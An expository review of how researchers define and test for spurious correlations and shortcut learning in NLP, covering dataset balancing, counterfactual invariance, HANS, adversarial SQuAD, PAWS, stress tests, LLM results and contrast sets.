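In SNLI, with p0 = 1/3 and the strict threshold, very many words failed the test. Earlier lists ranked words by how strongly they predict a label, which picks out extreme cases such as "nobody". The z-test also catches common words that only slightly favor one label. "For" and "to" had the two highest values for "neutral", probably because workers often added a purpose. "There" had the highest value for "entailment". In a random sample of 24% of the data, far fewer words failed the test, as the formula predicts for a smaller n.

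Gardner and colleagues then tested whether models learn these slight correlations between words and labels by giving them one-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 with the lowest. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI, gave the label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the high-z words. The difference was only 2.2 points for RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE, which has far less training data. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the experiment may not show how much a word like "to" affects the model's prediction in a whole sentence.

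Their own results also include an exception to the rule that all simple correlations are spurious. They applied the test to the parsing problem of deciding whether a phrase belongs with the verb ("ate spaghetti with forks") or the noun ("ate spaghetti with meatballs"), treating each pair of verb and preposition as a feature. The pair "have" and "of" almost always has the same answer, and they explain in a footnote that this is not an artefact, because English hardly ever allows "of" to attach to "have". That seems right, but recognising it takes knowledge of English grammar, which the z-test does not use.

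### The limits of balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that adding, removing or reweighting items until single-word correlations disappear can't work in general, because balancing too little leaves spurious correlations in and balancing too much removes what the model is supposed to learn.

Their example of too little balancing is a training set of four reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets the condition for a competency problem. A model can still memorise the pairs instead of learning how "not" changes meaning, and it will then label "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good".

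So the pairs need balancing too. But in this dataset the only way to balance them is to add a copy of each review with the opposite label, which leaves nothing to learn. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text has the same effect in any dataset.

This argument covers only the two extremes. In longer reviews, "very good" can occur in a sincere complaint, so dataset builders can balance many pairs without adding false labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove the shortcuts and keep the signal, and they concede that balancing has improved generalization in practice. Gardner and colleagues found some support for this in SNLI. Earlier research had shown that models trained on a filtered subset of its training data generalize better, and this subset contained far fewer biased words than a random sample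 of the same size.

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), two of whom co-wrote *Competency Problems*, later tried balancing on a large scale in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*. They applied the claim about single words only to NLI and to finding duplicate questions, where they considered it relatively uncontroversial. They weighted the training items so that thousands of words would each occur about equally often with every label. In Quora Question Pairs, this reduced the average gap between a word's label shares and an even split from 0.154 to 0.047. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the weighted data and compared its accuracy on test items where a word appeared with its usual label and on those where it didn't.

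The models still did better on the items with the usual labels. Small networks trained from scratch did too, so pretraining can't be the whole explanation. Meanwhile, the correlations between labels and pairs of words had become stronger. In SNLI, the average gap for a sample of 200 pairs grew from 0.059 to 0.122.

We would expect this if Schwartz and Stanovsky are right, but there are other possible explanations. Serrano and colleagues point out that giving a rare example more weight adds no variety, so the model still sees few ways in which "nobody" can occur in an entailment. The weighting also only partly worked, since the single-word gap fell from 0.057 to 0.040 in SNLI and grew in MNLI. On QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question, fine-tuned models showed no clear bias after the reweighting. Serrano and colleagues report significance levels rather than differences in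 accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much bias remained in the other models.

Schwartz and Stanovsky's second objection is that removing these correlations would be a bad idea even if it were possible. People rely on default assumptions when context is missing. When asked who the president of the United States is, they name the current one, although the answer would be different in a conversation about 2019 or a television series. Similarly, "amazing" is probably praise when there is no other clue, but a model that had seen the word equally often in praise and complaints would have no reason to guess that.

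Defaults can also make a model overconfident. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" to a version of RoBERTa trained on film reviews. The model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence, though nothing in the sentence shows whether the surprise was pleasant. They would generally prefer a model that declines to answer or asks for clarification in such cases.

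The point about defaults is a good argument against balancing training data but not against balancing tests, because testing a model doesn't remove anything it has learned. A model that treats "amazing" as praise by default and also interprets "not amazing" correctly can get every item of a balanced test right. Gardner and colleagues wanted balanced data for evaluation and only "presumably" for training, so the argument doesn't affect the more important part of their proposal.

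### Informative words and words that change the answer

Another way to define a spurious feature is to change it and see whether the correct answer changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a formal requirement for models. Let Z be something that shouldn't affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

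f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

Veitch and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a film's star rating from a review, with the genre as Z. If somebody replaces "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", who acts in romances, the predicted rating should stay the same. The definition makes clear what ignoring Z means, but somebody still has to choose Z. Veitch and colleagues call this choice a "problem-specific judgement", and note that using genre to predict sentiment may be reasonable in some applications.

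*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses an artificial language of short reviews, such as "the pizza was amazing", to show that being uninformative about the label does not imply being irrelevant to it, or vice versa.

Suppose that 75% of pizza reviews are positive and 75% of sushi reviews are negative. The word "pizza" is then informative, because a review that contains it is more likely to be positive. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review never changes whether the review is positive, so the label is invariant to the word.

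Now suppose writers use "was" and "wasn't" equally often in both praise and complaints. "Amazing" then occurs as often in complaints ("wasn't amazing") as in praise, and "wasn't" is also evenly split. Neither word predicts the sentiment on its own, but changing either one reverses it. A model can therefore need every word in a dataset even when each word is perfectly balanced between praise and complaints.

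Eisenstein's example also shows how unlikely perfect balance is. If writers use negation in only 10% of their reviews, whether positive or negative, "wasn't" remains uninformative but "amazing" indicates praise 90% of the time. This imbalance arises because people don't negate half of what they write, not because anyone is biased. Eisenstein suggests concentrating on features that are suspicious by both criteria, such as "pizza" but not "amazing", because they predict the label even though changing them doesn't affect it.

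Neither criterion separates "wasn't" from "amazing", though. Intuitively, "amazing" carries the sentiment and "wasn't" only reverses it, and the link between negation and contradiction in NLI was one of the findings that first got researchers interested in spurious correlations. Eisenstein concludes that singling out negation requires further justification.

### Needed but not enough

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a distinction that helps with negation. They borrow two quantities from the theory of causation:

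- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different, among examples that have both the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

The name "Spielberg" in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, since adding or removing it doesn't change the verdict. In NLI, the word "not" is often necessary for a label but seldom sufficient. For example, the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", and removing "not" removes the contradiction, but adding "not" to some other hypothesis needn't create one. A model should therefore use "not" together with the rest of the sentence. Joshi and colleagues argue that many of the features that researchers call spurious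 are of this kind, including word overlap in NLI.

They define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that this may make every feature in language spurious, because some context can always change a feature's effect. "Amazing" would count as spurious for the same reason as in *Competency Problems*. Their distinction is more useful than this definition because it shows which features a model should ignore and which it should combine with others.

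Both probabilities are hard to estimate exactly. They are averages over contexts, and "amazing" is presumably more necessary in a one-line review than in a long one full of other praise. They also depend on which replacement words one tries, and people have to label the altered examples.

### Matching the test to the definition

If a correlation is spurious when it fails on new data, the test should use new data, such as film reviews from another website. The correlation between "amazing" and praise will probably hold there, because people use the word for praise on most websites. Under Gardner and colleagues' theory, the test needs to include reviews with "amazing", half of which are complaints. A model that relies on the word alone would get only half of those reviews right, even if it did well on the other website.

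Under counterfactual invariance, the right test is to change the feature and check that the prediction stays the same. This works for names such as "Adam Sandler" and "Spielberg". It gives the wrong result for the word "not", because it passes a model that predicts "contradiction" for both "The differential will not grow" and "The differential will grow", and fails a model that labels both correctly.

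If a feature is necessary but not sufficient for a label, the procedure is the opposite, which is to keep the feature and change the rest until the label changes. With the same premise, "The differential will not shrink" is an entailment, and a model that treats every "not" as a contradiction gets it wrong. But the new material may be difficult for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues showed this for word overlap by testing RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, on two sets of items in which the hypothesis shares most or all of its words with the premise but doesn't follow from it. The model got 93.6% right on items from MNLI itself and 56.2% on items from HANS, McCoy and colleagues' challenge set. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives, so some of the errors may be due to unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

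Veitch and colleagues did choose negation words as Z in an experiment on MNLI, but they used a weaker condition than training the model to ignore "not" in each sentence, so the choice is less of a mistake than it looks by this reasoning. Their condition was that, among items with the same correct label, the predictions should be distributed in the same way whether or not there is a negation word. An invariant model must meet this condition, but other models can too. A perfect model meets it because it recognises all contradictions, with or without a "not". Penalising BERT for violating the condition greatly improved its worst-group accuracy (here, its accuracy on the worst of the groups formed by label and negation) and lowered its overall accuracy only slightly.

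They also tried to make the distribution of predictions the same with and without negation, regardless of the correct label, but this didn't help. A perfect model would violate that condition, because MNLI hypotheses with a negation word are more often contradictions. The paper also proves that full counterfactual invariance can force a model to discard information that is useful in every setting, unless the link between Z and the label is purely spurious.

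### Judgements that remain

None of these definitions determines what counts as a single feature. Gardner and colleagues mostly use words, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary". If each word is a feature, "not amazing" is a combination that a model should learn. But if each pair of words is a feature, "not amazing" is itself a spurious feature, and its correlation with the label should be removed by balancing the dataset.

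The direction of causation can also be unclear. Veitch and colleagues treat the label in MNLI as a cause of the text, because a worker wrote each hypothesis to fit a label. But one could equally say that the text causes the label, because an annotator has to read the sentences to choose it. Eisenstein calls the distinction "somewhat vexed". The direction of causation determines which of the two conditions in the MNLI experiment is the right one.

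Saying that a correlation should hold on new data is also not enough without specifying which data. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds in every possible dataset, so somebody has to decide which datasets matter, and papers rarely specify this. For the word "amazing", that might mean deciding how much sarcasm to expect.

Whether a correlation is spurious also depends on the purpose of the test. Knowing that experts are sentient is a shortcut if the test is meant to check whether a model reads the premise, but it is part of the task if the test is about who is sentient.

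## Test sets built against a named shortcut

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test for word matching and two related shortcuts in NLI. Other researchers have made challenge sets for question answering and paraphrase identification.

### The three heuristics in HANS

HANS targets three rules that a model might use to decide that a premise entails a hypothesis. Each rule gives the wrong answer in the example that follows it:

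- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words ("The doctor was paid by the actor", "The doctor paid the actor").
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words ("The doctor near the actor danced", "The actor danced").
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause ("If the artist slept, the actor ran", "The artist slept").

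The constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule, which is a special case of the lexical overlap rule, because a clause of the premise is always an unbroken run of words, and any such run contains only words from the premise. To separate the three rules, McCoy and colleagues made sure that no hypothesis in the lexical overlap items was an unbroken run of words from its premise, and that no hypothesis in the subsequence items was a complete grammatical unit of its premise.

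The narrower rules are more reliable on the MNLI training data. The lexical overlap rule is correct in about 89% of the cases where it applies. The subsequence rule has 1,274 supporting examples and 72 counterexamples, and the constituent rule has 1,004 and 58, so both are correct about 95% of the time.

The researchers generated the HANS items from templates. One template for the subsequence heuristic pairs "The N1 P the N2 V" with "The N2 V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each heuristic gives the right answer on five templates and the wrong answer on five others. Many templates come in opposing versions, like the passive sentences about the judge and the actor in the first section. With 1,000 items from each of the 30 templates, HANS has 30,000 items, half of them entailments.

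McCoy and colleagues also tried to block other ways of solving the items. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, which excludes pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", whose hypothesis a model could reject as absurd. For items that depend on how a verb can be used, they chose only verbs that occur at least 50 times in each relevant grammatical pattern in the MNLI training set.

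HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, while MNLI has three. The researchers merged "neutral" and "contradiction" because they often couldn't tell which was right. For example, given the premise "The judge helped the actor", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral, because the help may have gone both ways, or a contradiction, because readers usually assume it went one way. A model trained on MNLI still chooses among three labels, and both "neutral" and "contradiction" count as non-entailment. A model that picked one of the three at random would therefore get 67% of the non-entailed items right, compared with 33% of the entailed items.

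### Accuracy by heuristic and label

McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three other models, all trained on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN combines phrases according to a parse tree. The table gives their accuracy in percent, with a HANS average calculated from the six separate scores.

| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | HANS average |
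|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 55 |

The models labeled almost every item "entailment", as expected if they relied on the heuristics. They therefore got nearly all the entailed items right and nearly all the others wrong. Guessing could produce a similar average, but with errors on both kinds of item.

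The score on the non-entailed items would also be misleading on its own, because a model that always answered "neutral" would get 100%. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, show that this is a practical problem with recent models. When someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, most language models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. A model that recommends driving may have noticed this, or it may just treat driving as the safe answer. So the researchers wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden constraint, and measured

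S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model chooses the action the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and p_R is how often it chooses that action when the constraint doesn't apply. S is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that ignores the constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.00, the highest of the ten models, but its p_R was 0.18, and it came fourth on S.

For HANS, we can calculate S as the rate at which a model answers "entailment" on entailed items minus the rate on non-entailed items. For BERT, S is 0.95 − 0.84 = 0.11 on lexical overlap, 0.03 on subsequences and 0.14 on constituents. BERT distinguished the two kinds of item slightly, but much less well than its 84% accuracy on MNLI would suggest. On a balanced test, average accuracy equals (1 + S)/2, so S and the average contain the same information. Separate scores for entailed and non-entailed items are needed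 to show the direction of the errors.

In the results for single templates, BERT got 100% of the entailed passives right and 0% of the non-entailed ones, so S is exactly 0. Among the non-entailed lexical overlap items, it did best on those with a conjunction, getting 39% right. In one of these, the premise is that the doctors saw the presidents and the tourists, and the hypothesis is that the presidents saw the tourists. But BERT answered "entailment" on only 77% of the entailed conjunction items, compared with 61% of the non-entailed ones, which suggests that some of the 39% came from a general tendency to answer "entailment" less often for such sentences.

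BERT's results on conditional sentences are just as uneven. A sentence with "unless" entails neither of its clauses. BERT correctly rejected the clause after "unless" on about half of the items, such as "The senators ran" given "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor". But it never rejected the main clause, such as "The doctors resigned" given "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned". So BERT hadn't learned a general rule for how "unless" affects entailment.

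### Other explanations for the errors

The templates produce some strange English, such as "The senators paid in the office danced", and people find HANS hard too. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site averaged 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of the 200 participants for failing simple control questions. In an earlier study, workers from the same site had scored 92% on MNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS, so the items have right answers. The workers were about equally accurate on both labels (75% on entailed items and 77% on the others), which means difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' lopsided errors.

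Merging the labels can't explain the errors either, because both merged labels count as correct on the items the models got wrong. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed items was still only 4%, 2% and 20% for the three heuristics when the labels were merged before training instead of afterwards.

A more serious possibility is that BERT's training included too few passives and embedded clauses for it to learn to interpret them. McCoy and colleagues doubt this, since an earlier study had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They think that BERT had the grammatical information but that training on MNLI did little to make it use that information for inference. Retraining experiments, which come later, test this more directly. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in NLI data and models, describes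 one such experiment, in which researchers train the model on part of a challenge set to see whether it only lacked examples.

The result from Joshi and colleagues in the previous section also suggests that unfamiliar grammar causes some of the errors on HANS. HANS can't distinguish a model that relies on word overlap from one that answers "entailment" whenever the grammar is unfamiliar, because every item has complete overlap. Separating them would require items with equally unusual grammar but little overlap.

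### Distractors in SQuAD passages

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced a similar test for question answering before HANS. A model can answer many SQuAD questions by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question and picking a name or number of the right type. Jia and Liang ended each passage with a new sentence that would mislead a model using this shortcut without changing the correct answer.

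They call their main method AddSent. It has four steps, which they illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?":

1. A program changes key words in the question, replacing "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of roughly the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. It combines them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
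4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and others remove sentences that are still ungrammatical or that conflict with the right answer.

Up to five versions of each sentence remain after the last step, and AddSent uses the one on which the tested model does worst. Across 16 published models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

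Part of this drop comes from choosing the worst version. Jia and Liang also tried AddOneSent, which adds one of the approved sentences at random and so doesn't depend on the model. The 16 published scores then average 46.6, about ten points higher. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 with AddSent but only to 89.2 with AddOneSent, because AddSent gives people more chances to make a mistake. AddOneSent is the fairer comparison, and models still lost far more than people did.

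Word matching probably isn't the models' only weakness. In a further test on four of the models, the researchers added ten words of gibberish, which a program had adjusted word by word to lower scores as much as possible. The average F1 score fell from 75.7 to 6.7 when the program could use words from the question, and to 46.1 when it could use only common English words. Words from the question clearly caused much of the drop, but the models were also vulnerable to text with no deliberate connection to the question.

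A model trained on AddSent passages could pass the test without learning to read more carefully. AddSent always puts the distractor last and has one fixed fake answer for each of its 26 answer types, so the model might learn to ignore the final sentence or never to give one of the fake answers, such as "Central Park". *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) raises this problem and varies both the position of the distractor and the fake answers.

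### PAWS and pairs with the same words

Zhang and colleagues made PAWS, the paraphrase test from the first section, from Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences. A program labelled each word or name by type and rearranged words of the same type, turning "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" A language model scored the results for naturalness, and about 3% of the candidates passed this and the other filters. People then corrected or rejected awkward sentences without seeing the originals. Five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase, and the researchers used only pairs on which at least four agreed.

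Swapping words usually changes the meaning, and 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs were not paraphrases. To get more paraphrases, Zhang and colleagues machine-translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which reorders or replaces a few words. About 95% of the resulting pairs were paraphrases.

The dataset also pairs swapped sentences with retranslated ones. If the swap changed the meaning and the retranslation didn't, the new pair is a non-paraphrase that can contain replaced words too. With only the first two kinds of pair, a replaced word would nearly always have indicated a paraphrase, which would have created a new shortcut. The Wikipedia portion has 65,401 pairs, 44.2% of them paraphrases.

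The Quora portion contains only swapped pairs, and a model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score nearly 69% on it. A good score on it is therefore harder to interpret than a good HANS average, unless researchers report accuracy for each label.

### Stress tests and single-word changes

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues chose what to test by studying a model's mistakes. They took 100 MNLI items that a leading model got wrong and attributed 29% of the errors to word overlap and 13% to negation. For 26% they found no obvious cause. They then generated tests for the causes that a program could reproduce.

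Three of the tests add a statement that is always true. This doesn't change whether the premise or hypothesis is true, so it shouldn't affect the label. The word overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, and the negation test adds "and false is not true". The length test adds "and true is true" five times to the premise. Other tests introduce spelling mistakes, change numbers or replace a word with its opposite.

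The leading model, by Nie and Bansal, scored 74.2% on the matched part of MNLI, 47.2% on the word overlap test and 39.5% on the negation test. Most of the drop on the negation test may be due to strange wording rather than to the model taking "not" as a sign of contradiction. Both tests add an odd phrase to the hypothesis, but only the negation test's phrase contains "not", and the model lost 27 points on the word overlap test compared with 35 on the negation test. Across the six models tested, the phrase without "not" lowered scores on matched items by 10 to 27 points, and the phrase with "not" lowered them by another 3 to 10.

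The name of the word overlap test is also confusing. As McCoy and colleagues point out, adding "and true is true" lowers the overlap between the sentences. The test might therefore detect a model that treats low overlap as a sign of "neutral", but it can't detect one that treats high overlap as a sign of entailment.

People's labels agreed with the intended ones 91% of the time on the word overlap test and 85% on the length test, which Naik and colleagues consider similar to agreement on MNLI. The additions therefore probably did not change the right answers. However, a model trained without such phrases could still get these examples wrong even if it did not use a particular shortcut.

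Nie and Bansal's model had the highest MNLI score of the six models tested but the lowest scores on the number, word overlap, negation and spelling tests. This may have been partly because Naik and colleagues designed the tests around its mistakes, which would have given an advantage to a model with the same overall ability but different weaknesses.

The test with opposites has a different problem, because the intended answer to every item is "contradiction" and a model that always gave that answer would score 100%. One item pairs the premise "I love the Cinderella story" with the hypothesis "I hate the Cinderella story". Most of the models scored below 20% on the matched items, well below the 33% expected from guessing, which fits a preference for "entailment" when sentences share nearly all their words. One model reached 36.4%, but without items that have a different answer, we can't tell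 whether it recognised more opposites or answered "contradiction" more often.

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) avoided this problem by replacing words to create both entailments and contradictions. They report that leading systems did poorly on their set, although it was much simpler than SNLI and contained no new vocabulary. The systems had seen the words but hadn't learned enough about how their meanings relate.

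### Prompted language models

A prompted model can fail HANS simply because it hasn't learned how to answer. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, tested a large model from Microsoft and NVIDIA. With no solved examples in the prompt, it scored 51.6%, about chance. It gave the two permitted answers, "True" and "False", a combined probability of only 70% on average, and it was strongly biased toward one of them.

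Two solved examples raised the combined probability to 100%, and the model's accuracy with examples reached 73.2%. The examples came from different templates than the test item, so the model couldn't copy the answer to a similar item. Correcting for the model's preferred answer brought accuracy to 78.6%. Smith and colleagues still concluded that the model relies on overlap by default, but the score without examples had greatly understated what it could do.

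Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, ran a broader comparison called Shortcut Suite. They used 3,000 ordinary MNLI items and 3,000 HANS items for each heuristic. They also made a negation test by adding phrases such as "and green is not red" to the MNLI hypotheses. They asked models either to answer directly or to reason step by step first. In the table, the HANS columns give percent accuracy, first on non-entailed items and then on entailed ones.

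| Model and prompt | Ordinary MNLI | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Added negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct | 85.6 | 100.0 / 96.7 | 73.5 / 95.8 | 80.0 / 96.7 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 81.3 | 100.0 / 94.0 | 61.3 / 98.0 | 94.0 / 96.0 | 58.3 |
| Gemini-Pro, direct | 76.2 | 97.7 / 81.3 | 48.6 / 88.6 | 47.2 / 77.9 | 53.1 |
| Gemini-Pro, step by step | 72.7 | 94.6 / 68.0 | 56.3 / 65.9 | 58.9 / 74.9 | 65.2 |
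| LLaMA2-Chat-13B, direct | 54.3 | 42.2 / 99.0 | 6.0 / 99.7 | 0.8 / 95.9 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B, step by step | 56.3 | 74.6 / 59.7 | 56.8 / 52.5 | 41.7 / 53.9 | 49.2 |

GPT-4 did far better than BERT, even without being fine-tuned on MNLI for this test. LLaMA2-Chat-13B repeated BERT's pattern on the subsequence and constituent items, answering "entailment" nearly every time. These models are now several generations old, so their scores shouldn't be taken as estimates for current systems.

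Yuan and colleagues concluded that step-by-step reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. Their evidence includes LLaMA2-Chat-13B's gain of 40.9 points on the non-entailed constituent items, but the model also lost 42.0 points on the entailed ones, so its average stayed at about 48%. Its answers were no longer skewed towards "entailment", but it was no better at telling the two kinds of item apart. Gemini-Pro also gained on the non-entailed subsequence items but lost more on the entailed ones.

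Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects on GPT-4. Its accuracy rose by 14 points on the non-entailed constituent items and barely changed on the entailed ones, but it fell by 12.2 points on the non-entailed subsequence items and slightly on ordinary MNLI. The reasoning can contain the shortcut itself. Given "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro wrote that the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers" simply restated the premise.

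Solved examples can also push a model towards a shortcut. With three MNLI examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the non-entailed constituent items fell from 40.2% to 9.3%, while its accuracy on the entailed ones rose from 67.5% to 96.7%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models pick up biases from the examples. The researchers who tested the Microsoft and NVIDIA model, whose earlier result seems to conflict with this one, took their examples from HANS itself, where overlap does not predict the label.

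A model can also look resistant to the shortcut because it avoids the answer "entailment". With a direct prompt, Mistral-7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4, got 73.9% of the non-entailed subsequence items right, slightly more than GPT-4, but only 57.9% of the entailed ones, compared with GPT-4's 95.8%.

GPT-4's 54.3% on the negation test may not be due to negation alone. In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues added phrases without negation, such as "red is red", five times at various positions, and GPT-4 scored 67.4%, so odd additions seem to hurt it even without a "not". Some of the negation phrases also aren't logical truths. For example, a reader could reasonably say that no premise in MNLI entails "and history never change". The researchers chose among six phrases at random, so this one affects about a sixth of the entailed items, or roughly 6% of the test, far too few to explain a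 drop of 31 points. GPT-4 also answered "contradiction" more often than it did without the added phrases, as it would if negation words were misleading it.

### Passing one test and failing another

GPT-4 got every non-entailed lexical overlap item in HANS right but missed more than a quarter of the non-entailed subsequence items. The subsequence rule is a special case of lexical overlap, but the two sets of items share no templates, so a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. It may have learned to notice when two nouns change places and still be misled by a phrase such as "the professor recommended the bankers" that appears word for word in the premise.

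A model that avoids a shortcut in one task may still use it in another. Yuan and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on paraphrases, where it scored 73.7% on ordinary Quora pairs and 64.2% on PAWS. They found that models answered "duplicate" more often on PAWS, as they would if they relied on word overlap. GPT-4's perfect score on the non-entailed overlap items in HANS therefore didn't show that it had stopped using word overlap to judge meaning.

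## Small edits to existing test items

The sentences in HANS and PAWS came mostly from templates and word-swapping programs, so a model can fail on them because the wording is unfamiliar. Editing a few words of an item from an ordinary test set partly avoids this problem, because the topic, style and length hardly change. Most of the accidental cues also stay nearly the same.

An edit can change the correct answer or leave it as it was. Joshi and colleagues start from the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", which entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". Changing the hypothesis to "The teacher paid the doctor" makes the answer neutral, but changing it to "An actor paid the doctor" leaves the answer as entailment. A model that overlooks the edited word answers "entailment" both times and gets only the teacher hypothesis wrong, while a model that reacts to any change of wording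 may get that one right and fail on "An actor". A model can therefore pass either kind of edit for a bad reason.

### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) edited items from ten test sets by hand, usually so that the correct answer changed. The editors were researchers who knew the datasets well, in most cases because they had built them. One passage describes a man as "a dissolute alcoholic", and the model must judge whether "every other night" is a likely answer to how often he drinks. The editors changed the description to "who keeps very healthy habits", which makes that answer unlikely.

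They wrote the edits without looking at any model's answers, to avoid tailoring the test to one model's mistakes. Most edits took one to three minutes each.

An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. Formally, a contrast set for an item x is a sample from

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where y′ is the correct answer to x′, d is a measure of distance between texts, and ε is a small number. Gardner and colleagues left d to the editors' judgement. A model's consistency is the share of contrast sets in which it gets every item right, including the original.

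Unlike building HANS, editing existing items doesn't require knowing which shortcut is being tested. If an edit changes the correct answer but leaves a cue in place, a model that depends on the cue must get one of the two versions wrong, even if nobody has noticed the cue.

### From accuracy to consistency

Consistency is always at or below the lower of the two accuracies. Suppose that each original has one edited partner, that a model gets a share a of the originals right and a share b of the partners, and that c is its consistency. Then

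max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ c ≤ min(a, b)

If a model gets 90% of the originals and 70% of the partners right, its consistency is between 60% and 70%. It is 60% if the model never misses both items of a pair, and 70% if it also misses the partner of every original it misses.

A model that doesn't use the edited feature gives the same answer to both versions of an item. If there are two labels and the edit changes the correct label, the model gets exactly one version right, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency (the share of pairs with both answers right) is 0%. Guessing randomly on each item also gives an average accuracy of 50%, but an average consistency of 25%.

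The table gives the results for the ten datasets. The scores are percentages, but the scoring rule varies, and some datasets give partial credit.

| Dataset | Task | Edits per original | Originals | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | whether a film review is positive | 1.0 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | whether a statement supports a claim | 1.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
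| BoolQ | yes/no questions about a passage | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | questions that need counting or arithmetic | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | whether a sentence is true of two photos | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| MATRES | which of two events came first | 1.7 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Quoref | questions that depend on who a word refers to | 1.7 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| UD English | which word a prepositional phrase belongs to | 1.0 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
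| ROPES | applying a passage to a new situation | 1.0 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO | how long or how often things happen | 1.0 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

On IMDb, the accuracies on original and edited reviews allow a consistency between 78.0% and 84.2%. BERT's was 77.8%, just below that range, presumably because the accuracy on originals comes from a slightly different set of reviews. A consistency this close to the minimum means that BERT almost never got both versions of a review wrong. When it failed a pair, it had almost always given the positive and negative versions the same label.

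In the UD English sentence "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks". The editors changed it to "with great urgency", which belongs to "demanded". The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs, while guessing at random between the two attachments would get both right in 25%. If the parser's errors on the two versions were unrelated, the figure would be about 30% (0.647 × 0.460). Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser chooses based on the words "demanded talks with" and hardly ever changes its choice because of what follows.

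Consistency figures aren't comparable across datasets, because a single error fails a whole set and BoolQ's sets have nearly six items each.

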